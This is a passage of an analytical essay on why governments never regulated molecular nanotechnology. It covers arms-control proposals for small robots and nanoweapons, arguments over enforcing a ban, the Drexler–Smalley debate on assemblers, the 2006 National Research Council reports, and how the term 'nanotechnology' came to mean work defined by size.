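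Preventive arms control limits a weapon before any army has it, because states find it much harder to give up weapons they have already deployed. In the four-step procedure Altmann describes, researchers study the technology, study its likely military use, judge both against a set of criteria, and design limits and ways to verify them. The criteria are whether a weapon would undermine arms-control treaties or the laws of war, make war or an arms race more likely, or endanger people, the environment or society in peacetime.

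Very small robots did badly on all of these. An army could send them into another country before a war, ready to attack its communications. If the other side found a few, it might be unable to tell whether they were there to spy or to strike, which would give it a reason to attack first. In peacetime, criminals could send them into a house through the gap under a door.

Altmann recommended limits in seven areas and explained how inspectors could check compliance for most of them. The table lists the two kinds of robots and the two kinds of conventional weapons separately.

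| Subject | Proposed limit | Verification |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered sensors | Ban on self-contained sensors smaller than 3 to 5 cm | On-site inspection with magnifying equipment |
| Small arms and ammunition | Ban on any that contain no metal | On-site inspection |
| Missiles | Ban on those smaller than 20 to 50 cm, except fireworks and rescue lines for ships | On-site inspection |
| Implants and other changes to the body | Ten-year moratorium on non-medical uses, which countries could extend | Possibly the World Health Organization, with access to surgical records |
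| Armed vehicles without crews | Ban, or at least a human decision before any weapon fires | On-site inspection for the ban; no practical check on the weaker rule |
| Mobile machines smaller than 20 to 50 cm | Ban, with exceptions such as surgery and pipe inspection | Inspection of military sites, industry and biology laboratories |
| Small satellites | Ban on all space weapons | Observation from the ground and inspection before launch |
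| Chemical and biological agents | Agreement that the existing conventions cover artificial agents | Existing inspections for chemical weapons; a new protocol for biological ones |

The last row comes closest to molecular nanotechnology. The Chemical Weapons Convention defines a toxic chemical by its "chemical action" on living processes, but a microscopic machine might damage a cell mechanically. Altmann wanted member states to declare that any damage done by something smaller than a cell counts as chemical action. They could do this at a regular review conference, and he expected suitable meetings in 2006 and 2008.

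### What legislators and governments did with the proposals

Ibrügger, a German politician, presented Altmann's and Howard's ideas to the NATO Parliamentary Assembly in April 2005. The Assembly consists of legislators from NATO countries and cannot make law. His draft represented only his own views until the Assembly's science committee approved it. He wanted governments to discuss amending the chemical and biological weapons conventions, and said they might consider a separate treaty if the technology advanced as fast as enthusiasts expected. He also urged his colleagues to raise the matter in their own parliaments.

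In Germany this had already begun. Ibrügger describes a 2004 study for the Bundestag, the German parliament, that considered what to do if nobody could prove self-replicating nanorobots impossible. It recommended preventive measures, such as a ban on making systems that can replicate in the natural environment. Such a ban would have made law of almost the same rule as the only "must" in version 3.7 of the Foresight Guidelines. A large group of members of parliament prepared a motion asking the government to start discussions on arms control for military nanotechnology. Of the national debates in Ibrügger's survey, Germany's came closest to the proposals, but he reports no German law or treaty initiative resulting from it.

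Mike Treder of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology later suggested an International Nanotechnology Arms Control Treaty, or INTACT. In *A Nanotechnology Arms Control Treaty?*, the blogger Movanet (2007) quotes a plan to consult relevant organisations for the next draft of a white paper and so encourage an eventual treaty. The quoted passage lists difficulties, including commercial confidentiality and national security, but no duties or inspections. Movanet objected that small weapons are hard to monitor and that a few people could operate them. A treaty would therefore have to police companies and individuals as well as bind states.

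Ten years later, the same ideas were still only proposals. Article 36, a British organisation that scrutinises weapons, prepared *Nanoweapons* (2017) for the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts arms such as blinding lasers. The paper listed proposals for a new treaty and for amendments or clarifications to the chemical and biological weapons conventions, but it asked governments only to monitor developments, exchange information and consider nanomaterials when they review the legality of new weapons.

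The advocacy group Article 36 points out that the Biological and Chemical Weapons Conventions already forbid nanoscale forms of known poisons and germs for hostile use, along with devices made to deliver them. There is a strong argument that the conventions also cover new materials that harm the body in similar ways. Using a molecular machine as a poison would therefore probably be illegal, but these treaties would not prohibit building a replicator for peaceful purposes.

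### The case against any ban

Joy had argued that the new technologies were dangerous because they needed neither rare materials nor large sites. For the same reasons, a ban would be very hard to enforce. Reynolds, the law professor who had helped draft the Guidelines, develops this objection by comparing prohibition with military control and modest regulation.

One of the four problems he finds with prohibition is defining what to ban. A ban on assemblers alone would leave nearly all the research that leads to them legal, so only the last steps would have to be done in secret. A ban broad enough to stop that research would also cover chip manufacturing and many parts of biotechnology, and the public would be unlikely to accept that.

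Another argument against a ban was that nanotechnology research would be easy to hide. Inspectors can look for enrichment plants to find a nuclear programme, or trace unusual ingredients to find chemical weapons. Nanotechnology researchers mostly used computers and special microscopes, which were inexpensive and which laboratories often built themselves. Reynolds expected telltale equipment to appear as the field matured, but he thought a ban would come too late by then. Tracing raw materials would be little help either, since Drexler's assemblers would consist largely of carbon, which is everywhere.

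Officials would also have to approve in advance any research near the forbidden area. Reynolds thought this bureaucracy would slow honest scientists considerably while missing the people who hid their work.

He thought the biggest problem with a ban was that it would have to be perfect. If it stopped 99.999 per cent of research but missed a few secret projects in rogue states, those states would have a monopoly on a powerful technology, and everyone else would lack the knowledge to defend themselves. The Guidelines reject bans for a similar reason.

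A simple calculation shows how demanding this is. Suppose that 1,000 laboratories could do the work, and that a ban has a 99.9 per cent chance of stopping each one, independently of the others. The chance that it stops all of them is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

so at least one will probably get through. If the winner of an arms race could dominate the rest, each country also has a reason to be that one, or to fear that its rival will be. Fast replication makes matters worse, because a secret factory could multiply many times over between inspections.

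Military control would keep the research going but make it secret. Reynolds saw the attraction, since steamships and repeating rifles had once given Western powers almost unchallenged supremacy. But he doubted that secrecy would last, citing the US Atomic Energy Act, under which some information is secret from the moment someone thinks of it. In 1953 a scientist who had worked on the wartime bomb wrote to the Atomic Energy Commission to ask for a safe for weapons calculations he had done in his own laboratory. He had no security clearance, so the law barred him from seeing his own results. Reynolds thought such rules would work even less well for nanotechnology, because the knowledge was more widespread and experiments were easier. Secret military machines would also get less testing than civilian ones, and officials might control who received new medical treatments.

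That left modest regulation with open civilian research, modeled on the rules for recombinant DNA. Reynolds wanted containment in laboratories, export controls, professional ethics and machines designed to be safe. He distrusted strict rules partly because regulators often fail to apply them. The US workplace safety agency, for example, worked under a very demanding law but had set controls for only ten toxic substances.

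Reynolds's preferred policy does not pass his own test of perfection. He says the real problem is abuse rather than accident, and he admits that determined offenders could get around licences and that encryption would not stop all misuse. His case therefore depends on defence. If research is open, he argues, honest countries will at least know enough to respond when somebody cheats. Joy thought the defences would be as dangerous as the weapons, and Altmann saw no sign that defence would have the advantage over attack. If they are right, open research might leave more people able to build the weapons and no reliable protection from them.

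### How much verification could achieve

Altmann avoids much of the problem of definition and concealment by choosing limits that an inspector can see. To enforce his ban on small robots, an inspector would check whether a machine moves and how long it is, without having to decide whether it contains nanotechnology. With a size limit of 20 to 50 centimetres, the naked eye would usually be enough, and Altmann would supply microscopes for anything smaller.

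The drawback of his ban is its breadth, since it would start at the development stage and apply to civilians, including toy makers. It would have been easiest to introduce when few people wanted small robots, but camera drones of about that size are now ordinary consumer goods. His proposal shows that some limits could have been verified, and that the chance to adopt them easily can pass quickly.

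He also answers the argument from perfection. He writes that terrorists and failed states are unlikely to develop such weapons themselves and would more probably get them from countries with advanced industries. An agreement among those countries, backed by export controls, would therefore remove much of the danger. In the calculation above, it might cut the number of programmes to stop from 1,000 to ten, which would raise the chance of stopping them all to about 99 per cent.

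Rivalry also looked less pressing in 2005 than the general argument suggests. The United States spent four to ten times as much on military nanotechnology as the rest of the world combined, and Altmann described it as probably in an arms race with itself. It could have held back for years without falling behind, giving diplomats time to negotiate a treaty. Altmann acknowledged that the US government then preferred military superiority and played down multilateral agreements.

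States have controlled fields with both peaceful and military uses before, including chemistry. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the use of toxic chemicals for hostile purposes but lets industry use them for peaceful ones. Member states declare what they have and accept inspections, seals and sampling. Altmann thought these methods would also be sufficient for new nanotechnological agents.

Biological weapons are a less encouraging case. Ibrügger repeats Freeman Dyson's account of how American biologists, chiefly Matthew Meselson, convinced the Nixon administration that these weapons endangered the United States itself. Nixon renounced them in 1969 without waiting for other countries, and the Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972. So a leading power can give up a dangerous technology without being certain that its rivals will too. But the convention has no inspection system,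 and negotiations to add one broke down in 2001. The Soviet Union joined the convention and then ran a large secret weapons programme for years.

Neither the Chemical Weapons Convention nor the Biological Weapons Convention is 99.999 per cent effective, but both are worth having. A ban that works most of the time saves lives, and a single hidden stock of nerve gas or anthrax would not let its owner rule the world. Demanding near-perfect enforcement makes sense only if one successful violation would be decisive. Gubrud feared that outcome from self-replicating factories, but it is much less plausible for a metal-free pistol or an insect-sized robot.

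Altmann's replies are therefore weaker for molecular manufacturing than for the weapons he studied. If a factory can copy itself, someone who steals one can build an industry from it, and it then matters little that only a few countries could have designed the first. Altmann concedes part of this. Checking on small and pervasive technologies would take inspections as intrusive as those that governments carry out on their own citizens and companies, and armies could not accept this while doing their traditional job, because they rely on secrecy. He concludes that countries would have to depend less on national forces and move towards an international monopoly of legitimate force, which is close to Gubrud's integrated security system and about as hard to achieve.

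The enforcement argument is a good reason to doubt that a ban on assemblers would have held, but it does not fully explain why governments did so little. Negotiations never began, so they did not fail over inspections. Officials may have expected failure and decided not to try, but Ibrügger's survey of parliaments and governments mentions nobody who turned down a treaty for that reason. Modest regulation also made little progress, although it needed neither foreign inspectors nor perfect compliance. Governments could have attached the Guidelines to their own research grants, as James Von Ehr of Zyvex had wanted, whatever their rivals did.

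## The view that there was nothing yet to regulate

If a government had made the Foresight Guidelines a condition of its research grants, they would have applied to almost no projects. Many scientists and officials thought this was reason enough to leave the subject alone. Assemblers did not exist, and at least one eminent chemist thought they never could. A rule about them would have applied to no one, while companies were already selling nanomaterials whose effects on health were largely unknown.

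Some of the proposed rules did look strange because there was nothing yet to regulate. *Recombinant DNA and Self-replicating Molecular Manufacturing* (Lewis, 2009) describes a treaty that the entrepreneur Martine Rothblatt suggested in 2006, which would have given one international organisation the exclusive right to produce self-replicators. Nobody could make them, so there were no factories to inspect and no accidents to learn from.

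People who thought regulation premature disagreed about how remote the machines were. Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University who had shared the 1996 Nobel Prize, said nobody would ever build them. Physics World's *The future of nanotechnology* (2004) called visions of grey goo "probably wide of the mark", but said a "radical nanotechnology" might still bring great benefits. *A Matter of Size* (2006), the National Research Council's review for the US Congress, said it was too early to tell.

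If Smalley was right that molecular assemblers are impossible, governance did not stall, because there was nothing to regulate. Waiting also made sense if the machines were possible but distant, but only as long as somebody would notice them getting closer.

### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Smalley set out his case in *Scientific American* in September 2001. He was not opposed to nanotechnology. He had helped discover buckminsterfullerene, a cage of 60 carbon atoms, and had founded a company to commercialise his work on carbon nanotubes.

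Smalley began by explaining why Drexler's plan needed replicators. A single assembler that placed a billion atoms a second would take about 19 million years to put together 12 grams of carbon. He estimated that if assemblers could copy themselves, within a minute there would be enough of them to do the same job in a fraction of a millisecond.

Smalley then gave two reasons why such a machine could not work. The first was the "fat fingers" problem. The atoms around a new chemical bond all affect one another, so he thought an assembler would have to control many of them at once, with an arm for each. The fingers on those arms would also be made of atoms, and so many fingers would not fit in a space about a nanometre across. The second was the "sticky fingers" problem. An atom would bond to the finger holding it, so the arm would often be unable to release it in the right place. Smalley called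 both problems fundamental and concluded that self-replicating mechanical nanobots "are simply not possible in our world".

Drexler and seven colleagues replied later that year. Many reactions involve only two molecules, they wrote, and one can sit on a surface while a single tool brings the other to it. The tool can make a precise product without steering every nearby atom. They agreed that an atom would stick to the tool in some reactions, but saw no reason to think it would in all of them. A designer would have to find reactions in which the atom binds more strongly to the workpiece than to the tool.

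Their best evidence was the ribosome, which builds proteins to a plan without running into either problem. If the problems were fundamental, cells could not make proteins.

They also corrected the speed Smalley had assumed for an assembler. *Nanosystems* had assumed a million operations a second, and they calculated that a machine running at Smalley's rate, a thousand times faster, would overheat and fall apart within milliseconds. The error showed that Smalley had not engaged closely with the design. But correcting it strengthened his point that the plan depended on replication, because at the slower speed a single assembler would need 19 billion years to make 12 grams of material.

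### Chemistry with and without water

In April 2003 Drexler published an open letter complaining that Smalley was attacking something nobody had proposed. He said his own designs used tools more like enzymes, the proteins that speed up and direct reactions in living things. Drexler wrote again in July, and on 1 December *Chemical & Engineering News* printed an exchange between them. Baum (2003), *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, introduced them as "two of nanotechnology's biggest advocates".

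Smalley apologised for any offence and said that *Engines of Creation* had first got him interested in nanotechnology. He also accepted that something like an enzyme or a ribosome could do precise chemistry, which the Foresight Institute took as a change of position. But he asked where a nanorobot would get its enzymes and how it would repair them.

Smalley also asked what liquid the assemblers would work in. He argued that enzymes need water, and that an assembler that worked in water could make only the kinds of material that living things make, not steel or a crystal of silicon. An assembler that worked without water would need a different chemistry, which he called "a vast area of chemistry that has eluded us for centuries", and he wanted Drexler to say what it was.

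Drexler answered that the machines in *Nanosystems* used neither enzymes nor solvents. In a liquid, molecules collide at random and often react in unwanted ways. With mechanosynthesis, machinery would keep reactive molecules apart and bring them together only at the chosen place. He wrote that with well-chosen reactants, the standard theory of reaction rates implied about a million operations a second, as reliable as the switches in a computer. Simpler assemblers working in a liquid could build the first of these machines.

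Smalley replied that simply pushing two molecules together would usually give the wrong product, so the arm would still need something like an enzyme at its tip, and therefore a liquid for it to work in. He accused Drexler of living in "a pretend world" and of frightening children. By then the two men were also arguing about who could speak for the field.

### What the exchange left unsettled

Drexler had the stronger argument about fingers. The ribosome is a sound counterexample to any general claim that molecular machines cannot build precisely, and Smalley did not defend the many-armed assembler in 2003. The New Atlantis, a magazine about technology and society, went further in 2004 and said that no one had sustained a scientific case against Drexler's ideas since 1992.

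Smalley's question about chemistry was harder to answer. The ribosome builds proteins in water, but that does not prove that a machine can build hard, diamond-like parts without water. The writer Steven Edwards pointed out in a 2006 book that *Nanosystems* describes a manipulator arm of four million atoms without specifying which atoms they are or how to assemble them. Ray Kurzweil, who thought Drexler had won, cited experiments in which enzymes worked in liquids other than water. These experiments weaken Smalley's claim about water, but they do not show that a factory could work without any liquid.

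To prove his case, Drexler needed a set of reactions that could make every part of an assembler, including the tools that carry out the reactions. Each reaction also had to be reliable enough to build a machine with millions of atoms. NASA's engineers had faced the same closure problem, on a larger scale, in their lunar factory. Smalley had to show that no such set of reactions was possible. Neither man proved his case, and neither could have done so in a few pages of a magazine.

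Even if Smalley's argument was entirely correct, it gave regulators no reason to stop worrying about artificial replicators that resembled living cells. He denied that anyone could build a mechanical replicator out of hard materials, but he accepted that enzyme-like tools could do precise chemistry in water. Every living cell does this kind of chemistry and also copies itself.

### The studies that Congress ordered

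Two days after the exchange appeared, the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act became law. It authorised nearly $3.7 billion for five agencies from 2005 to 2008. It also required two special studies from the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science.

Reynolds's complaint that Congress had asked about something chemists could already do applied to only one of the two studies, which asked whether molecular self-assembly was feasible for manufacturing. The other study kept the House bill's list of topics. According to the U.S. Code, Congress wanted to know whether the responsible development of nanotechnology needed "standards, guidelines, or strategies". It listed six subjects, starting with self-replicating machines and ending with the use of nanotechnology in developing artificial intelligence. Foresight's agenda had therefore become part of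 the law, but only as a list of questions.

The Council appointed a committee of 23, with members from universities, companies such as IBM, a national laboratory and the Union of Concerned Scientists. Its report came out in 2006.

### "Cannot be reliably predicted"

The National Research Council committee answered the feasibility question in a chapter of its report, *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006). In self-assembly, components jostle at random until they settle into a stable arrangement, as water molecules do when they freeze. The parts of a bacterial ribosome, about 55 proteins and several molecules of RNA, can assemble this way in a test tube. Manufacturers already used self-assembly to make membranes and simple medical sensors, so the committee could easily say it was feasible.

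It also explained why simple self-assembly would not be enough for very complex products. The process has no way to correct mistakes. If each of N parts has a probability p of going wrong, independently of the others, the share of products without a fault is

(1 − p)ᴺ

With one error per million parts, 99 per cent of products with 10,000 parts would be perfect, compared with about one in 22,000 of those with ten million parts. Living things and factories avoid such failures by checking and sorting components as they go, which takes more than self-assembly.

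The committee therefore considered a broader question than Congress had asked, whether anyone could make complex systems with molecular precision. It found some encouraging experiments. In the 1990s, researchers at the University of Illinois covered silicon with a single layer of hydrogen atoms and removed chosen atoms with a current from a microscope's tip. By 2004, Australian scientists had used this method to put single phosphorus atoms at selected places in a silicon crystal. The committee saw no fundamental physical barrier to patterning matter at the atomic scale. If the smallest features on mass-produced chips kept halving in size every five years, factories would reach that scale around 2046.

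Drexler's proposals were harder to judge because so few of their key ideas had been tried. The committee accepted that his arguments used established science. But the tools needed to build his structures did not exist, and computer modelling could show that a structure would be stable but not how to make it. The committee compared his work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on space travel by rocket. The comparison was fair, since rockets did eventually reach space, though more than half a century passed before one put a satellite into orbit.

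The committee wrote in its closing pages that the range of reactions, error rates, speed and efficiency such systems might eventually achieve "cannot be reliably predicted at this time", and it was equally uncertain about the best research route. It advised the government to fund researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations linked to the theory, and suggested that the researchers start by defining a few basic steps critical to the long-term goal.

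Drexler later called these recommendations favourable. They do support more research into his ideas, but the committee left it to future experiments to determine whether the machines would work or, as Smalley argued, were impossible.

### The question about guidelines

The committee was much less willing to address the topics Congress had listed for the study of responsible development. The National Research Council wrote in its preface that it had discussed the "more futuristic aspects" of nanotechnology, such as its use in developing AI "and similar topics popularized in science fiction". It decided that assessing the need for standards in such areas would be "premature and speculative at best", and chose to address "potential real risks rather than perceived risks".

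The committee had the full list, since the National Research Council's *Statement of Task* repeats all six topics. It heard from Jacobstein in February 2005. The next month it held a two-day workshop on responsible development, with one session on defensive technologies, human enhancement and ethics. Together, the chapter on responsible development, the preface and the workshop dealt with the topics as follows.

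| Topic in the Act | What the committee did |
|---|---|
| Self-replicating machines | No assessment; two workshop speakers mentioned public attitudes to such robots |
| Release of such machines into nature | No assessment |
| Encryption | No assessment |
| Defensive technologies | A workshop talk on the ethics of military nanotechnology |
| Enhancement of human intelligence | A workshop talk on the ethics of enhancement |
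| Use in developing AI | Named in the preface as an example of a premature topic |

The National Research Council's chapter on responsible development dealt mainly with nanomaterials. Studies of other very fine particles, such as soot, outnumbered studies of engineered nanomaterials by about 100 to one. Two research groups had put carbon nanotubes into the lungs of rats and mice and found toxic effects different from those of ordinary carbon particles. But the committee concluded that nobody could yet rigorously assess how dangerous these materials were. It recommended more research, with some precautions in the meantime to protect workers, the public and the environment.

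Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering had already given similar advice on toxicity. Their 2004 report *Nanoscience and Nanotechnologies*, as summarised by the National Research Council, recommended that the government start an interdisciplinary research programme on toxicology. It also recommended life-cycle assessments, which add up the resources a product uses and the pollution it causes from raw material to disposal. The government at first agreed that more research was necessary but announced no plan for it. In December 2005 it published a report on what was known about the risks of nanoparticles and where the gaps were.

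Giving priority to materials already in production was reasonable because so much about them was still unknown. Toxicologists could expose an animal to nanotubes and measure the result, but they had no assembler to test. There was also little public pressure to address replicators. At a workshop that the National Research Council summarised in an appendix, Dietram Scheufele of the University of Wisconsin reported that 706 Americans surveyed in 2004 were most worried about losing their privacy and least worried about self-replicating robots.

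Still, the committee responded to the lack of data on nanomaterials by asking for research and precautions, while for molecular manufacturing it asked for research to help develop the technology but declined to consider whether guidelines might one day be necessary. Congress had asked it only to assess whether rules were needed, not to write them. The committee could have answered that they were not needed yet but that the question should be revisited if particular experiments succeeded, and its own chapter on self-assembly contained most of the support for that answer. Its remark about science fiction suggests that the subject's reputation may have counted against it, in addition to the lack of evidence.

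### Lewis on timing

In 2009 Lewis, who expected self-replicating nanotechnology to arrive, made a more careful case for waiting. He compared the technology with recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genes from different organisms. Scientists agreed on safety rules for recombinant DNA work at the Asilomar conference in California in 1975.

Lewis argued that Asilomar succeeded because it dealt with one urgent question about a technology that already existed. Researchers had voluntarily put off certain experiments and could not go ahead until they knew what containment would make the work acceptably safe, a question science could in principle answer. The organisers deliberately left out disputes such as the ethics of gene therapy and the patenting of organisms, which might have delayed agreement for years.

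Self-replicating nanotechnology met none of these conditions. Lewis called it a "visionary proposal" that most scientists doubted and that was still decades away. No one was delaying the next ten years of basic research until there were rules about escaped replicators. He concluded that serious discussion would begin only when there was consensus that the technology existed or was very likely to arrive soon. He thought the proper counterpart to recombinant DNA in 2009 was nanomaterials.

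The argument that there was nothing yet to regulate is better than the claim that assemblers were science fiction, because it explains what an early meeting would have lacked. The people at Asilomar could match levels of containment to particular experiments, whereas the Foresight Guidelines, drafted in Monterey, had to be based on guesses about what the experiments would be.

But Lewis was predicting when people would take the problem seriously, not when they should. In the meantime, he recommended that regulators use nanomaterials to set a precedent for open discussion, and that researchers study 3D printers that make some of their own parts as an early model of self-replication. He also expected the debate to last decades, perhaps like the one over climate change, which is a poor argument for waiting until a threat is obvious. Sandler (2009), in *Nanotechnology*, listed "Too Soon to Tell"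 as one of three misconceptions about the field's social and ethical issues.

### Where the technology stands

Nobody had built an assembler or a nanofactory by December 2026. Kurzweil (2003), in *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly*, predicted that by the 2020s molecular assembly would provide tools to fight poverty and disease and clean up the environment, but it has done none of this so far.

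Experimenters have nevertheless made progress on the point that divided Drexler and Smalley. Using a modified scanning tunnelling microscope, whose extremely fine tip can work on single atoms, researchers have carried out the first mechanosynthesis outside biology. They have used mechanical positioning to add material at a chosen site and to remove it. This is evidence against Smalley's broadest claim, since the positioning determines the result of the reaction without an enzyme. But these are single steps in a laboratory, and nobody has linked enough of them to make a useful product, let alone another machine.

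Drexler puts more weight on proteins. In a 1981 paper, he proposed that scientists learn to design proteins and then use them as parts for the first molecular machines. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and researchers struggled for decades to find chains that would fold into the shapes they wanted. AlphaFold, an AI program from Google DeepMind, now predicts a protein's shape from its sequence, and other AI models generate designs for new proteins. Drexler writes in *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, an essay that cites research from 2024, that the old obstacle "has melted away".

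Drexler is right that protein design has improved enormously, but the claim in his title covers only the first steps toward nanofactories. He accepts that the chain of further developments "remains long", with several more generations of materials and devices after the first protein machines. Designed proteins also belong to the kind of chemistry that Smalley thought possible, so their success does not show that the later, dry machines will work. Drexler now considers nanofactories secondary, and he expects AI to transform manufacturing through robotics and automated research whether or not they are ever built.

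### Was it right to wait?

The sceptics have been closer to right about timing than the enthusiasts. In the twenty years since the committee reported, no one has been harmed because governments didn't regulate assemblers. An early law might also have done some damage. Rules copied from the Guidelines of 2000 would have targeted a design that its inventor soon stopped proposing for industrial use, and rules that used Howard's broad definition of nanotechnology would have covered much of chemistry.

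Slow progress doesn't prove that officials were right to ignore the question at the time. They could not have known how slow progress would be, and their own advisers had told them nobody could reliably predict what the technology would achieve. A small chance of a very dangerous machine can justify some cheap preparation, even if the machine never appears. The government was spending over a billion dollars a year on nanotechnology, and three specialists working full time on how to recognise and contain a replicator would have cost perhaps a thousandth of that.

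The objection that a rule would have bound nobody is also weaker than it sounds, because states would have given up very little by accepting one. The German study's proposed ban on machines that can replicate in nature would not have interfered with any existing laboratory. States accepted this kind of rule in the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, when they gave up any claim to own the Moon two years before anyone landed on it. But rockets were already flying and the United States had set a date for the landing, so the example also fits Lewis's view that agreement comes when a technology looks close.

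The committee's treatment of AI shows that "premature" can be an unreliable judgment. In 2006 the committee set aside both AI and molecular manufacturing as speculative, grouping AI with other subjects from science fiction, and offered no way to tell which would need attention first. Twenty years later, molecular manufacturing is still a proposal, but people use AI every day. It runs on chips with features measured in nanometres, made by methods descended from those the committee described.

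Officials could reasonably have decided in 2006 to write no rules and wait. The weakness of that policy was that nobody had to monitor progress. Congress had ordered each of the special studies only once. The Act required the National Research Council to consider ethical and environmental concerns in general in its later reviews, but not to return to self-replicating machines. The committee had asked researchers to define critical experimental steps, but it did not suggest that officials use those steps as signals to reopen the question. When Drexler announced that AI had removed the main obstacle, the Act did not require anyone to check whether he was right.

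## The view that the word was redefined and the law followed the new meaning

Another explanation of the stall is that the word "nanotechnology" changed meaning and officials wrote rules for the new meaning. Once it covered anything smaller than 100 nanometres, self-copying machines became an oddity at the edge of a large field of powders, coatings and computer chips, and anyone who warned about them seemed to threaten that field's funding. This would explain why the committee that set replicators aside in 2006 grouped them with science fiction.

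### A definition by size

The National Nanotechnology Initiative defined nanotechnology by scale, as work to understand and manipulate matter between about 1 and 100 nanometres in size, where "unique phenomena" make new uses possible. *Too Enabling to Fail* (Surber, 2025), a doctoral thesis on nanotechnology governance in Europe, treats this as the consensus definition. The definition does not refer to machines or to building to a plan, so sunscreen pigments and transistors can both qualify.

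Drexler gave his account of the change in a letter added to *Engines of Creation* in 2006. Researchers who already worked on thin films, small particles and large molecules found that their work attracted much more interest when they called it nanotechnology. Conferences, companies and government programmes followed. Films and video games had turned his assemblers into "nanobots" that would eat the world. The new nanotechnologists couldn't deliver the advances he had described and had no plans to release dangerous nanobots, so they told people that all of it was nonsense. He wrote that molecular manufacturing became "a taboo subject for a decade" in the United States, and that the Initiative's founders avoided inviting any speaker or spending any money that might suggest the idea deserved consideration.

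Drexler was a party to the dispute, and he offers no documents showing what the founders intended. A later article in The New Atlantis gives some support to his account of the result. It said that no federal nanotechnology money had gone to the kind of work he proposed, or even to the exploratory experiments that the National Research Council had recommended. That claim may be slightly too strong, because the American military did call for proposals on fabrication at near-atomic precision.

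"Redefined" is also a little unfair to the other side, because Drexler was not the first to use the word. Surber traces "nano-technology" in the scientific literature to a 1974 paper by Norio Taniguchi, a Japanese engineer interested in very precise machining. Drexler eventually gave the word up, saying in his 2003 exchange with Smalley, which Baum introduced, that he now called his goal "molecular manufacturing". By the time of a conversation written up by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (2015), he preferred "atomically precise manufacturing", because "nanotechnology" now often referred to unrelated materials science.

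The size-based definition did not exclude replicators by itself, since an assembler whose arm is a hundred atoms long falls within the range of 1 to 100 nanometres. If the Initiative left assemblers out, people must have made that choice separately.

Supporters of the nanotechnology programme still invoked the promise of Drexler's vision. In November 2003, Representative Michael Burgess told the House that the world was moving "from an age of miniaturization to an age of self-replication". The White House website described making parts atom by atom. Adam Keiper, who collected these examples for The New Atlantis, argued that politicians believed they were investing in that vision and would not have spent billions on stain-resistant trousers. If he was right, the older meaning still motivated spending but not precautions. These examples are better evidence for the redefinition view than Drexler's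 complaint, because they come from the programme's supporters.

### The part played by the press

Sociologists call this kind of sorting boundary-work. Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, treated the line between science and non-science as a practical problem for scientists. By contrasting their work with something less respectable, they gain authority and career opportunities, deny both to people they regard as pseudoscientists, and protect their research from political interference. Nanotechnologists around 2000 had reason to want all of these, because they had new money, a rival claimed to have founded their field, and campaigners were asking for a moratorium.

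The best-known study of boundary-work in nanotechnology, Kaplan and Radin's *Bounding an emerging technology* (2011), covers journalists as well as scientists. Using the Drexler–Smalley exchange as a case study, Kaplan and Radin compared accounts of the debate without asking who won. They also described how each man used it to influence the direction of the field, and examined the role of the magazine that published it.

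*Chemical & Engineering News*, which printed the exchange, belongs to the American Chemical Society. Kaplan and Radin call such publications "para-scientific media". They have close ties to scientific journals and borrow some of their authority, but they are also meant to attract readers from outside the specialty, as a head-to-head argument between two famous men does. According to Kaplan and Radin, the two men and the people at the magazine were using each other, and a complicated set of uncertainties was reduced to two positions, for and against assemblers. This left little room to say that some parts of Drexler's proposal looked sound and others did not. Kaplan and Radin argue that this polarisation influenced policy and research agendas.

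The popular science press had been making this distinction for years. In April 1996 *Scientific American* ran a six-page news story on nanotechnology that Drexler's supporters considered inaccurate and biased. The Foresight Institute's *Foresight Debate with Scientific American* records four rounds of dispute before the magazine printed a correction. Merkle published a complete rebuttal on the web, and Carl Feynman, son of the physicist Richard Feynman, wrote to object to the magazine's use of his father's name. Five years later the magazine published Smalley's essay against nanobots.

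Drexler thought the essay had worked, and told Smalley in his second open letter that "your words have been remarkably effective in changing how this issue is perceived" (quoted in Salon, 2003). Howard Lovy, an editor at a nanotechnology trade magazine, wrote in *Clash of nanotech titans* (2003) that his own publication had raised Smalley "to the rank of the gods". He also thought the government had already decided that molecular manufacturing was impossible and not worth studying.

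These examples support Kaplan and Radin's description of how the boundary was drawn, but they are weaker evidence of its effect on policy. The exchange they studied appeared on 1 December 2003. Congress had passed the nanotechnology bill in November, so the exchange cannot have changed its text. Any press influence on the Act must have come from the earlier coverage.

Granqvist and Laurila, who studied the American field from 1986 to 2005, add that boundary-work had limits. Popular movements such as Drexler's had told stories that made the public receptive to nanotechnology. Scientists benefited from those stories when they adopted the idea, but this also left them unusually exposed to outside intervention. Researchers who had gained from the excitement about tiny machines were badly placed to tell people that the fears had nothing to do with their work.

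### How "molecular self-assembly" got into the Act

Drexler's supporters thought they could identify when the new meaning entered federal law. An earlier House version of the 2003 bill called for a study of molecular manufacturing, covering the main scientific and technical barriers and how long the work might take. The final version called instead for a study of "molecular self-assembly".

In *Molecular Nanotechnology*, Rawstern (2003) gathered the reactions on a website he edited. Chris Phoenix wrote that self-assembly was a much more limited subject whose name was "similar enough to fool people". The science writer Philip Ball reported that some readers had taken the clause as a challenge to Drexler's side to prove their case. Ball himself concluded that its drafters had wanted to avoid mentioning Drexler's version of nanotechnology, and he could not see what the study was for.

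The critics blamed the NanoBusiness Alliance, a trade association. Its executive vice president, Nathan Tinker, more or less confirmed this to Lovy. That autumn, he said, the Alliance's leaders had told Senator John McCain's staff that the House bill contained a "troublesome section" on molecular manufacturing and self-replicating machines. They argued that the government should concentrate on technologies with a fairly clear market in the next 15 years or so. But the Alliance's head, Mark Modzelewski, publicly ridiculed the idea that "some devious cabal" had removed the study. He told Reynolds, one of the critics, that the industry took health and environmental questions seriously and for that reason kept Drexler's "comic relief" out of them.

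Tinker had little to gain by inventing the story, so the lobbying probably happened as he described it. He could not speak for the senator's staff, who may have had other reasons for changing the text.

The substitution was also incomplete, because self-replicating machines stayed on the list of topics for the Act's other study. The National Research Council's committee, not a lobbyist, set them aside there. That choice fits the theory of boundary-work better than the lobbying does, because it required no conspiracy, only a group of respectable scientists who saw some of the listed topics as outside their field.

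### Honest reasons to keep the fields apart

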